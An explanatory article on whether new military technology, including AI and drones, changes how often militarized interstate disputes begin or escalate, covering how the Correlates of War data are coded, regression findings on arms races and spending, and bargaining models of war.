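# Does New Military Technology Cause More Militarized Disputes Between States? The Evidence and Its Application to AI

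## What a militarized interstate dispute is and how disputes are counted

A militarized interstate dispute (MID, or "dispute" for short) is a case in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Disputes include both the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and an exchange of fire between border troops over stray mules. Political scientists have compiled lists of disputes going back to 1816, and use them to study what makes states more or less likely to threaten or use force, including alliances, trade and the weapons they hold.

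The spread of AI through armed forces has revived the old question of whether new weapons bring more disputes. A new technology may change how often disputes start, how far they escalate towards war once they have started, or both, and evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. The figures for both effects rely on a few definitions and counting rules, and some of those rules affect the answer.

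### The definition

The standard list of disputes is the Correlates of War (COW) Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. COW is an academic project that also keeps the standard lists of wars and states. *Militarized Interstate Disputes, 1816–1992* (Jones, Bremer and Singer, 1996), the source of the project's working definition, defines a dispute as a connected episode in which one member state threatens, displays or uses military force "short of war" and explicitly directs it at the government, officials, armed forces, property or territory of another state.

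The act must be *explicit*, meaning deliberate, overt, and ordered or approved by a government. Bad relations alone don't count, nor do angry speeches that don't threaten force or operations that remain secret.

The action must be *military*, so sanctions, tariffs and expelled diplomats do not count. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller 2023) counts a blockade but not a border closure, because a state that closes its border denies entry only to its own territory.

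The actor must be a *member state*, meaning one on COW's list of states. This rules out rebels, militias and terrorist groups, however well armed, as well as some governments. Montenegro fought in the First World War but was not on the list, so *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) leaves out its battles. The codebook also leaves out the partisan warfare in Yugoslavia, Albania and Greece during the Second World War.

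The act must be directed at another state. A navy that seizes a foreign fishing boat has acted against a private crew, but COW's rules count the seizure if the boat's government protests. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *Codebook for Protest-Dependent Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2014*, move these cases to a separate file.

The words "short of war" are slightly misleading, since the list includes wars. Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019) state in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* that wars are a subset of disputes. COW counts a conflict as a war if it involves sustained battle between the forces of two or more states and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in total.

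### Five levels of hostility

Coders give each state in a dispute a hostility level from 1 to 5, based on the most serious thing it did. The dispute's level is the highest that any participant reached.

| Level | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No militarized action | None by this state | Jordan in the Gulf War of 1990–91: COW lists it beside Iraq, but it took no military action |
| 2. Threat | Threats to use force, blockade, occupy territory, declare war, or use chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Cyprus and Turkey threaten each other for a day in 1965 |
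| 3. Display | Shows of force, alerts, mobilization, border fortification, border violation | Hungary puts its border guards on alert in February 1994, fearing a reprisal from Yugoslavia |
| 4. Use of force | Blockade, occupation, seizure, attack, clash | Pakistan occupies territory in a dispute with India in 1963 |
| 5. War | Sustained battles | The Crimean War, which grew out of a Russian–Ottoman dispute of 1853 |

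Level 1 applies only to individual participants. A dispute must include at least one threat, display or use of force, so disputes as a whole are coded from 2 to 5.

Gibler and Miller warn against reading the scale as a measure of how serious a dispute is. The American blockade of Cuba in 1962, which might have led to nuclear war, was a level 4 action, and so is a clash between two border forces over goats and mules. Battle deaths are not a reliable measure of seriousness either. *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!*, an essay on the University of Alabama's international conflict site, compares the Berlin Blockade, which involved no battle deaths, with a 1965 clash between Turkey and Syria in which two Turks died because of a stray herd of sheep. Disputes also do not have to move up the scale one level at a time. Jones and colleagues found that many begin with a use of force, without any earlier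 threat.

### From incidents to disputes

The smallest unit in the data is the incident, a single act such as one threat or one attack. Coders assign two incidents to the same dispute if they have the same participants and location, share at least one issue, and are no more than six months apart. Otherwise, according to Maoz and colleagues, the incidents are separate disputes. Both sides act in a typical dispute, but a series of acts to which the target never responds also counts.

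The six-month rule can make the number of disputes fall while the number of incidents rises. If a state sends a patrol over the same border every eight months, the gaps are long enough that each patrol starts a new dispute. If a new technology lets that state send a patrol every month, all the patrols count as a single dispute. Gibler and Miller, for example, treat the fighting between Israel and Lebanon from 1993 to 2014 as one confrontation lasting twenty-one years. A count of disputes can therefore miss a change in how often incidents occur within each dispute.

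About 85 percent of disputes have one state on each side. The rest are harder to handle because one dispute can contain as many as 144 opposing pairs of states. Maoz and colleagues counted 377 disputes with more than two participants.

COW has identified more than 2,400 disputes between 1816 and 2014. Its separate war list has 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, so about 4 percent of disputes become wars. That figure is rough because COW sometimes links several disputes to one war.

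### From disputes to dyad-years

To explain why disputes happen, researchers must compare the cases where one occurred with the cases where none did. They therefore use the dyad-year, which is one pair of states in one year. The United States and Canada in 1920 is one observation, and the same pair in 1921 is another. A world of 190 states has 17,955 pairs, so each year adds 17,955 observations. A "directed" dyad-year also distinguishes which state acts against the other, which doubles the number.

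Nearly all of these observations are zeros. More than nine pairs in ten have never had a dispute, and a small minority account for most recorded disputes. Some researchers keep every pair, while others limit the sample to neighbours or to "politically relevant" pairs, meaning those that share a border or include a major power.

In the usual design each dyad-year gets a 1 if a new dispute began and a 0 if none did. France and Italy in 1860 show what this loses. (COW uses "Italy" here for the Kingdom of Sardinia, which was then absorbing its neighbours.) Three disputes between the two began that year:

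- In September, Italy went to war with the Papal States, and France came in on the papal side three days later.
- Also in September, Italy began a war with the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies. France joined that one in November, against Italy.
- A third dispute, again from September, had France and Italy as its only two parties.

In the dyad-year data, all of this becomes a single 1. The political scientist Steven Miller, who uses the case to illustrate the problem, points out that researchers must also decide which dispute the 1 stands for. One common procedure keeps the dispute with the most deaths, then breaks ties by hostility level and by length. For 1860, a rule of that kind ranks one of the two wars, in which France was mostly a third party, above the dispute between France and Italy.

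Around 500 dyad-years contain more than one dispute. Britain and the Soviet Union, for example, had six under way in 1920. A study of technology that uses a yes-or-no measure can detect disputes between pairs that had none before, but it will largely miss additional disputes between pairs that already had them. If a weapon raised the number of new disputes between a hostile pair from one a year to three, the measure would show no change.

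### Onset and escalation

Onset is the start of a new dispute. A dispute escalates when it moves to a higher level of force, up to war. Researchers study onset using every dyad-year in the sample. To study escalation, they use only the cases where a dispute began and examine which became severe.

The dispute between Germany and the United States during the First World War shows the difference between onset and escalation. Maoz and colleagues code a single onset, in February 1916, when Germany threatened to declare war. The dispute then escalated over sixteen months. Submarine attacks on American ships raised it to level 4 in 1916, and it reached level 5 in June 1917, when the first American force arrived in France.

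Giving a whole dispute a single score can lead a study to misdate a war. COW's entry for the Kargil War between India and Pakistan begins in 1993. Only a few dozen soldiers died in the first years, according to Miller, and the skirmishes of 1999 may have killed as few as 352, but the cumulative total was close enough to 1,000 for the dispute to be coded as a war. A study that assigns the final score to the year of onset therefore dates the war to 1993. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the choice of date determines whether the war is counted before or after the tests.

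A technology could push onset and escalation in opposite directions. For example, a government might send a drone over a border where it would not have risked a pilot, so more disputes would begin. But the other side might shoot the drone down and leave the matter there because nobody had died, so fewer disputes would escalate. Whether drones actually have these effects is an empirical question. If they do, someone who looked only at onset would reach the opposite conclusion about how dangerous drones are from someone who looked only at escalation.

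### Reading an odds ratio

Many of the statistical results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the factor by which some condition multiplies those odds. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the event is less likely under that condition.

Suppose a pair of states has a 1 percent chance of a new dispute in any year, or odds of 1 to 99. If a weapon doubles the odds to 2 to 99, the probability becomes 2/101, or about 1.98 percent. Doubling the odds of a rare event therefore nearly doubles its probability. The absolute change is still small, about one extra dispute per century for that pair. Doubling the odds of a more common event raises its probability by a smaller proportion, for example from 50 percent to 67 percent.

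The number of wars depends on both how often disputes begin and how often they escalate. If 10,000 dyad-years each have a 1 percent chance of onset and 4 percent of disputes become wars, the expected result is 100 disputes and 4 wars. If a technology then doubles the odds of onset and halves the odds of escalation, disputes almost double to about 198, but only about 2 percent of them become wars, so there are still about 4 wars.

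Those numbers could also arise without the technology making states more restrained. If it added 98 trivial disputes to the original 100, and the same 4 serious ones still ended in war, the share of disputes reaching war would fall from 4 percent to about 2 percent. An odds ratio below 1 for escalation may mean that states act with more restraint once a dispute has begun, or it may only mean that a larger share of disputes are minor.

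### The related data sets

In *The MID5 Dataset, 2011–2014*, Palmer, McManus and colleagues call COW's list the most widely used data set on conflict between states. There are several others, and studies of the same question do not always use the same one.

The dyadic MID data, from Maoz and colleagues, break large disputes into the pairs of states that acted against each other. This excludes pairs such as the United States and Finland in the Second World War, which were on opposite sides but never fought.

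Gibler, Miller and Little reapplied COW's own rules to its list of disputes. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, they propose removing 373 disputes, almost 15 percent of the total, mostly because they found no codable military incident or because the case duplicated another.

Gibler and Miller's Militarized Interstate Confrontation data are a stand-alone replacement for the COW list. The data also cover 1816 to 2014, and a companion file records each threat, display of force, use of force and battle separately.

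The International Crisis Behavior data come from a different project and start in 1918. They cover several hundred international crises, in which leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a heightened chance of fighting. Most of these crises are far more serious than a typical MID.

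## What makes disputes more or less likely

States often buy new weapons because they already expect trouble. If two hostile neighbours both acquire drones and then clash, the drones may not have contributed to the clash. A study of a weapon's effect therefore needs to estimate how many disputes the same states would have had without the weapon. Political scientists base that estimate on a few features of each pair of states, such as a shared border, the balance of power and the type of government on each side.

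### The standard model

Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) set the template for this research by comparing all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 to find which features were associated with the outbreak of war. In a model that included seven features, a shared border had the strongest association with war, followed by the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy, of democracy, and of overwhelming superiority on one side.

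Researchers have since applied the design to disputes as well as wars. They usually fit a logistic regression, an equation for the odds that a new dispute begins between a pair in a given year:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³

Here p is the probability of a new dispute, each x is a feature of the pair of states, and each b is the weight of that feature. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio for a one-unit increase in the feature, with the others held fixed. The constant b₀ sets the odds when every x is zero.

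The regression includes terms in t, the number of years since the pair's last dispute, because two states that clashed last year are more likely to clash this year than two that have been at peace for fifty years. Without these terms, the regression would treat every year as an independent observation and make the results look more certain than they are. The squared and cubed terms let the risk fall quickly at first and then level off.

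peacesciencer, a free software package by Steven Miller, includes a version of this model for politically relevant pairs from 1816 to 2010. With almost 104,000 dyad-years, it gives these results:

| Feature of the pair | Measure | Odds ratio for a new dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Land border | Yes or no | 2.9 |
| Balance of power | Weaker state's capabilities divided by the stronger state's | 1.57 |
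| Major power | At least one of the two is a major power | 1.15 |
| Defence pact | The two have promised to defend each other | 0.89 |
| Democracy | Score of the less democratic state | 0.61 |
| Wealth | GDP per head of the poorer state | 1.34 |
| Militarization | Soldiers per head of population in the less militarized state | 1.30 |

For the four features that are not yes-or-no, the ratio is for an increase of two standard deviations, which is roughly the difference between a low value and a high one.

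In the model, two states that face each other across water have about a 4.5 percent chance of a new dispute if they had one the year before, neither is a major power, they have no defence pact, and they have average values on the model's other variables. With a land border, the chance would be about 12 percent. Five years without a dispute would roughly halve the odds in either case.

Lagazio and Russett object in *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992* that the correction for t, the time since the last dispute, assumes that time and the other features affect the risk of a dispute separately. Trade, for example, tends to fall when a conflict breaks out and recover afterwards, so it moves with t. The same problem would arise with a weapon that states buy in the years just after a dispute.

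Lagazio and Russett also tested how well such features predict disputes. For the Cold War, their model correctly identified 82 percent of disputes and 72 percent of non-disputes. Because disputes are rare, most of the disputes it predicted could still be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 dyad-years contained a dispute, the model would catch 41 of them but also raise 266 false alarms. For the decades before the Cold War, accuracy was lower, at nearly 65 percent for both disputes and non-disputes. Much of the variation therefore remains unexplained, and technology or other factors might account for some of it.

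### Borders, territory and rivalry

Neighbours have more opportunities to fight and more to fight about, and the border term cannot separate the two. The political scientist John Vasquez and others in the "steps to war" school emphasize motive. They argue that disagreement over territory is the main underlying cause of war, and that arms races and similar policies are steps that make a peaceful settlement harder to reach.

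The model above has no term for contested territory, and its only measure of rivalry is the time since the last dispute. If rivals adopt a weapon sooner than other states do, researchers using a model with no measure of rivalry will blame the weapon for disputes that the rivalry caused. One remedy is to compare rivals only with other rivals.

### Power, wealth and democracy

Pairs of states with roughly equal strength have more disputes than lopsided pairs. The usual measure of strength combines troops, military spending, total and urban population, energy use, and iron and steel output. It doesn't include what a state's weapons can do, so an army with better sensors or software scores higher only if it also costs more, has more soldiers or comes from a larger economy.

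Bremer found that war was less likely between advanced economies, but in the newer model, disputes are more likely between richer states. The two studies cover different periods and use different measures, so their results are not directly comparable. They could also both be true if rich states have more minor disputes but fewer wars.

The model gives each pair of states the democracy score of its less democratic member, on the reasoning that one autocracy is enough to endanger the peace. *Triangulating War* (2018) instead counts a pair as democratic only if both states score above six on POLITY, a scale of regime type. The effect of democracy is among the best-known findings in the field, but its size, and sometimes its statistical significance, depends on such choices and on which other variables the model includes.

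### Alliances

The defence-pact term covers pairs of states that are allied with each other, not a target's alliances with third states. Many researchers hold that a target's allies deter attack, because an aggressor might have to fight them too. Others reply that an alliance can alarm a rival or embolden the state it protects.

Campbell (2024), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, argues that both sides have neglected why alliances form. States look for allies when they feel threatened, and the threat also makes conflict more likely. Some parts of that threat, such as a rival's intentions, are hard to measure, so Campbell modelled how alliances form and how disputes start together, allowing for unmeasured causes that affect both. The effect of alliances then disappeared in both directions. Studies of weapons face the same problem, because states acquire weapons for many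 of the same reasons they seek allies.

### Trade

Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, used COW data from 1976 to 2014 to test whether trade makes disputes less likely. The model compares each pair of countries with itself over time and controls for anything that affects one country's relations with all others in a given year. Doubling trade lowered the chance of a dispute by about 0.05 percentage points, a small change, though disputes occurred in only about 0.44 percent of observations. The effect was strongest between two democracies, and Ito found no effect between two authoritarian states.

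An influential 2008 study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig reported that trade between two countries reduces conflict between them, while trade with the rest of the world increases it. Ito reproduced this pattern using trade in the same year as the dispute, but not using the earlier study's four-year lag.

Conflict also reduces trade, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The 2008 study tried to use tariff preferences for poor countries to isolate changes in trade unrelated to conflict. Ito corrected errors in the tariff variable and got results so weak that he abandoned the method and used the previous year's trade instead. This helps ensure that trade is measured before a dispute starts, but two governments that expect a dispute may already have cut their trade.

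### Arms races

Military build-ups are the closest thing in this literature to the arrival of a new technology, but the match is loose. An arms race may only add more ships of an old design, and a cheap new weapon may barely change a defence budget.

Michael Wallace's 1979 study reported that 23 of 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (82 percent), compared with 3 of 71 disputes without one (4 percent).

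Paul Diehl published a reanalysis in 1983 but could not reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race. He argued that the measure could mistake a build-up by one side for a race between two. He also objected that most of the evidence came from the world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate pairs of states. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the wider war had been going on for years. In Diehl's count, 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race became wars (23 percent), compared with 9 of 73 without one (12 percent). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in so small a sample.

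*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tried to settle the argument by testing the rival measures of arms races on the rival samples of disputes. In one of its tables, which applies Diehl's measure to all disputes between major states, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 percent), an odds ratio of about 3.9. If arms races and war were unrelated, about 6 of the 53 would have become wars, and a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. More recent data on strategic rivals (states that see each other as competitors and threats) show similar rates. In those data, 20 of 95 confrontations after a mutual build-up became wars (21 percent), compared with 180 of 2,229 others (8 percent), though the measure of build-ups is still provisional.

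These figures all measure escalation, so they leave out any dispute that an arms race prevented. Suppose arms races had no effect on the number of wars but deterred states from minor disputes. At the 8 percent rate, Sample's 14 wars would have come from 168 disputes. If arms races had prevented 115 of the minor ones, 53 would remain and the table would be the same.

In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) tested whether disputes are more likely to begin during arms races. They studied strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, including years without disputes, and identified arms races independently of whether a dispute occurred. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars. This held when they modelled the two steps separately to account for hostility that might cause both arming and fighting. They found no sign that arms races deterred conflict.

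This is the most direct evidence here that build-ups raise the number of disputes, but it does not remove the selection problem. According to *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, states are most likely to race when they already compete over something important. Restricting the sample to rivals partly addresses this, but rivalries still have better and worse periods, and states have more reason to arm in the worse ones.

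### Military spending

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, study military budgets instead of arms races. Using data on 161 countries over 75 years, they test whether a country that raises its military spending is more or less likely to be in an armed conflict in the same year and up to twenty years later. Unlike a MID, their outcome includes civil wars and requires at least 25 battle deaths in a year, which excludes most threats, alerts and border incidents. It also records only whether a country is in a conflict, so it doesn't separate new conflicts from continuing ones.

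Their basic equation is:

Conflict(i, t+h) = country effect + year effect + γ · log spending(i, t) + β · conflict(i, t−1) + error

The country effect removes whatever is permanent about country i, such as a dangerous neighbour. The year effect removes worldwide changes. The term for conflict in the previous year accounts for the tendency of conflicts to continue. γ is the remaining relationship between spending in year t and conflict h years later.

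With no controls, a 12 percent rise in spending, a typical yearly change, goes with a 0.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of being in a conflict, which averages 26 percent. With all the controls, the same-year relationship disappears. The coefficient on spending, γ, falls from 0.042 to 0.004, with a standard error of 0.008. This result depends partly on the period, because γ is positive whenever Benmelech and Monteiro end their sample before 1997.

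Over the longer run, the 12 percent rise in spending is associated with a chance of conflict about 0.6 percentage points lower. A country that raised spending by 12 percent every year for ten years, roughly tripling it, would reduce its risk of conflict by 8.3 percent, from 26 percent to about 24 percent. Spending has a clearer effect on how deadly conflicts are. When the sides' combined spending rises by 12 percent, annual battle deaths rise by 1.8 percent.

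Governments arm when they expect danger, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of military spending on disputes. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) modeled this by estimating each country's risk of a deadly dispute, then using that risk to help explain its military spending. Benmelech and Monteiro do not claim to have removed the problem, but they argue that it can only push their estimates upwards, because it makes spending look more dangerous than it is. If the estimate is still zero or negative, the true effect is unlikely to be positive.

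That argument fails if something else both raises spending and lowers the risk of conflict. Economic growth could do this, but adding GDP to the long-run model barely changes the results. Benmelech and Monteiro also calculate that unmeasured factors would have to be at least 1.5 times as influential as the measured ones to cancel the long-run effect. This is reassuring only if the measured factors are a fair guide to the unmeasured ones, and the model includes little that resembles a government's private expectation of war.

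The long-run decline comes entirely from conflicts with rebels and other non-state groups. Spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states, which accounts for only about 3 percent of the observations.

Benmelech and Monteiro also study pairs of states, adding the two military budgets together. They again find no significant effect on direct conflict between the two. They find a significant effect only when they include indirect conflict, such as one state supporting the other's enemies. An 11 percent rise in joint spending is then associated with a 5 percent lower risk of conflict ten years later, relative to an average risk of about 2 percent a year. This sample contains at most 61 conflicts and leaves out every pair that never came into conflict, including any pair whose weapons prevented conflict throughout. When they include those pairs, the effect is no longer significant.

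## How new military technology could change the number of disputes

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end would both do better to agree on a similar outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that any account of war between rational states must therefore explain why they failed to reach such an agreement. A theory of how technology causes disputes must explain this too, because the fact that a weapon makes attack more attractive does not, on its own, explain why states would fight.

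### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B both want a territory, and that the whole territory is worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses a from the fighting and B loses b, measured on the same scale. A's expected value from war is then p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b.

A peaceful split gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers the split to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + b. Both states therefore prefer peace at any split in the interval

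p − a < x < p + b

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so it exists whenever war costs anything. The result assumes that neither government enjoys gambling and that the territory is divisible. Fearon argues that states can in principle make almost any issue divisible by adding payments or trading one issue for another, but he accepts that this is often difficult or impossible in practice.

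Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 0.15 of the value of what is in dispute. A will accept any share above 0.45, and B will let A have any share below 0.75. If a new weapon cuts A's losses to 0.05, perhaps because drones replace pilots, A will insist on at least 0.55. The range of splits that both sides prefer to war shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20 but does not disappear, so lower losses alone do not explain why states fight.

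It might explain a dispute, though. If A holds half the territory, it can't credibly threaten war before the weapon arrives, because it prefers its half to a war. Afterwards it prefers war to its half, and B should give up at least another 0.05 to keep the peace. If diplomats arrange this quietly, nothing enters the dispute data. If A has to mobilize troops before B gives way, COW's coders record a dispute, even though the two states settle. The model shows which settlements would hold, but not how states move from one to another, and many disputes happen during that move.

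### Uncertainty about an untested weapon

The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose both costs are still 0.15, but A puts its chance of winning at 80 percent while B puts A's chance at 40 percent. A demands at least 0.65 and B offers at most 0.55, so no split satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the combined cost of war, here 0.30.

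New weapons are a likely source of such disagreement. Nobody has seen them in a major battle, and the state that built them knows more than its rivals about how they performed in trials. Fearon argues that each government's incentive to mislead the other keeps them from sharing what they know and reaching a common estimate. A state with a poor weapon would also claim to have a good one, so rivals have little reason to believe the claim. A state with a good weapon may not want to demonstrate it, because doing so could help an opponent defend against it.

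Japan faced both problems before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff estimated that Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew far more than Russia did about how much a decade of reform and investment had improved the Japanese army. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

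Because any government can claim to be strong or determined, those that want to be believed take actions that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilizing troops. Many of these actions are displays of force, so they count as disputes themselves. They also make it harder to back down. Uncertainty about a weapon should therefore make disputes more likely both to start and to escalate.

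Under uncertainty, a lower cost of war also has an effect that it lacks in the basic model. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 60 percent, but A does not know B's cost of war, which is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.20. A can demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case, or 0.80, which B will accept only if its cost is high. If B rejects the larger demand, the two go to war.

| A's own cost of war | Value to A of demanding 0.65 | Value to A of demanding 0.80 | A's choice |
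|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.65 | ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.625 | The safe demand |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.675 | The risky demand |

When A's cost of fighting falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the chance of war rises from zero to one half. Cheap weapons therefore increase the risk of war most between states that cannot judge each other's willingness to fight.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024) find in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when states have different information about the balance of power. But the uncertainty a new weapon creates should fade as states see it used. If this uncertainty causes disputes, they should rise soon after a weapon appears and then fall back, a pattern that a study averaging over several decades might miss.

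### Shifts in power

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides agree about everything, including who would win. It arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's deal once it has the power to demand a better one. A new weapon can create this problem before anyone has deployed it.

In a simple model, a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. D would win a war in the first period with probability p, but R is about to field a new weapon that will cut D's chance to p − s in the second. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A war reduces D's total payoff by a and R's by b, and neither state discounts the future.

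- If D fights now, it expects to win both periods' worth with probability p, so its value is 2p − a.
- If D waits, R can offer it everything today, which is worth 1. In the second period R could get 1 − (p − s) − b by fighting, and it will not settle for less. That leaves D with at most p − s + b, for a total of 1 + p − s + b.

D fights now if 2p − a is greater than 1 + p − s + b, which simplifies to

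s > 1 − p + a + b

With p = 0.7 and costs of 0.1 each, D attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 0.5, from 70 percent to below 20 percent. If the chance will fall to 10 percent, for example, fighting now is worth 1.3 to D and waiting is worth at most 1.2. D may attack even if it does not fear an attack by R, because, as Fearon points out, a declining state goes to war to avoid the peace it would later have to accept.

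This threshold assumes that R will offer D the best terms it can credibly promise. In Fearon's version, R instead dictates terms once it is strong and leaves D only what D could get by fighting. With the same numbers, the threshold then falls to 1 − p, or 0.3. R would promise D better terms to avoid a war, but D knows that R would have no reason to keep the promise.

Even 0.3 is a large shift for one weapon to cause. The threshold is lower when the future is longer, because a D that doesn't fight accepts a worse position in every later period in return for a single period of concessions. In a version with no final period, analysed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war if war destroys a fifth of what the states are dividing and both are very patient. Powell's general condition is that the shift from one period to the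 next must exceed what the two sides save by avoiding war. A weapon that spreads slowly, or that both states adopt together, is unlikely to cause a shift that large.

This mechanism mainly predicts escalation to war. It also predicts that the state without the new weapon will start disputes before its rival acquires the weapon. A study that compares a country's disputes before and after it acquires a weapon would count these disputes in the earlier period, so the weapon might appear to have reduced conflict.

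Fearon suggests that the rising state could give up or limit some of its new strength so that its rival has less reason to attack. This is harder when the technology also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* gives the example of a net for clearing debris from orbit, which looks much like a weapon for taking down satellites. A state may be unable to give up the weapon without giving up the civilian tool, and its rival may be unable to tell which one it has built.

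### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how easy technology and geography make attacking relative to defending, whichever side attacks. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its most influential form in 1978, arguing that war is more likely when attackers have the advantage. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, proposes measuring it by either the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources or the extra resources an aggressor would need for a given chance of success. He calls a period "offense dominant" if conquest is easier than usual, because conquering is almost never easier than defending.

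Van Evera lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. Several of them work because small changes in relative strength matter more when conquest is easy. Suppose one state has twice the forces of another, and the ratio then reverses. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, neither state can conquer the other before or after the reversal. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, the reversal changes which state can conquer the other. Governments therefore have more reason, when conquest is easy, to resist small losses, hide their plans and attack before a rival catches up.

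The item on the list most relevant to the number of disputes is the *fait accompli*, in which a state acts without warning and leaves others to accept the result or fight. Van Evera expects it to become both more common and more dangerous when conquest is easy. Seizing a strip of land this way is a use of force, so the dispute begins at level 4 of the hostility scale. He also expects the same effects when states wrongly believe that conquest is easy.

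Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, warns against confusing the offense-defense balance with one state's lead. Germany may have gained power over its neighbours because it understood tanks first, while the balance hardly changed. Many writers say that tanks favoured attackers in the 1930s because Germany used them so successfully soon afterwards, but defenders might have had the advantage if all armies had used tanks as well as possible. Defenders are conventionally thought to have had the advantage on the Cold War front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where both sides had large tank forces.

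A technology that gives one state an advantage can shift the bargaining range without narrowing it. If a lead in tanks raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, and war costs each state 0.15, the range moves from 0.45–0.75 to 0.65–0.95. The states can still agree once they have adjusted the split. A technology that helps whichever side attacks can raise the value of attacking for both states at once, which narrows the range from both ends.

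Fearon and Van Evera also disagree about what the offense-defense balance should include. Van Evera includes alliances and diplomacy, because a state is harder to conquer if others will come to its aid. Fearon objects that this brings the theory close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. Including alliances also makes the theory less useful for judging the effect of a weapon, since the alliances may be a response to the weapon.

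An advantage for attackers might make leaders more cautious. Fearon argues that it makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. A ruler willing to risk losing a border province may be unwilling to risk losing the capital. Van Evera accepts the logic but says there are very few historical examples of policymakers who reasoned this way. Counts of past wars are relevant evidence, but the balance between offense and defense is difficult to measure over long periods.

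### First-strike advantages

Some weapons give an advantage to the side that uses them first, for example because they can destroy an opponent's aircraft on the ground. Let A's chance of winning be f if it strikes first and g if B does. A will now accept no less than f − a, and B will concede no more than g + b. The range of settlements acceptable to both has a width of a + b − (f − g), so no such settlement exists when the advantage of striking first, f − g, exceeds the combined cost of war, a + b.

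With costs of 0.15 each again, if A wins 70 percent of the time when it strikes first and 50 percent when it strikes second, the range runs from 0.55 to 0.65, a third of its former width. If the figures are 80 and 40 percent, A demands at least 0.65 and B concedes at most 0.55, so no range remains. There are still splits that both would prefer to war, but neither state can trust the other not to attack.

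Less extreme cases can still be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, models a case in which attackers have the advantage but each state still prefers peace to launching an unprovoked attack. Two outcomes are then stable. The states stay at peace if each expects the other to, but both attack if each expects the other to attack.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons before then, and those benefits became a concern only late in the July crisis. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely make other problems worse, because they narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war and so leave less room for bluff or error. If he is right, they should have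 little effect on how often disputes begin and more effect on how quickly a serious one escalates.

### Cheap force and small stakes

Fearon's model expresses the cost of war relative to the value of what the states are fighting over, so cheap weapons can matter most where little is at stake. Suppose states A and B both claim an islet worth 10 units to each, and A has a 60 percent chance of taking it by force. If an operation with crewed aircraft would cost A 8 units in expected losses, the expected result is (0.6 × 10) − 8 = −2, and A would rather give up the islet than fight for it. If drones cut the cost to 2 units, the expected result is 6 − 2 = 4, and A can credibly threaten to fight over an issue it would previously have let go.

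*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two states, each of which can challenge the existing division of a territory by sending in its forces. A challenge has a cost that only the challenger knows, including the soldiers and equipment it needs and any foreign condemnation, minus any political benefit at home. A state makes the challenge only if this cost is below a cutoff, so a technology that lowers the cost for both states produces more challenges. If the extra challenges are minor and the target can answer them at little cost, a smaller share of disputes should escalate, but the number of wars may not fall.

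The burden of making a challenge is different from the harm done by the conflict that may follow. Baliga and Sjöström find that making conflict more harmful can also make it more likely. When only one state makes a challenge, the other must concede something or fight. The more it fears a fight, the more it concedes, so the prospect of a more harmful war makes challenges more rewarding. But if both states challenge at once, neither backs down and they fight.

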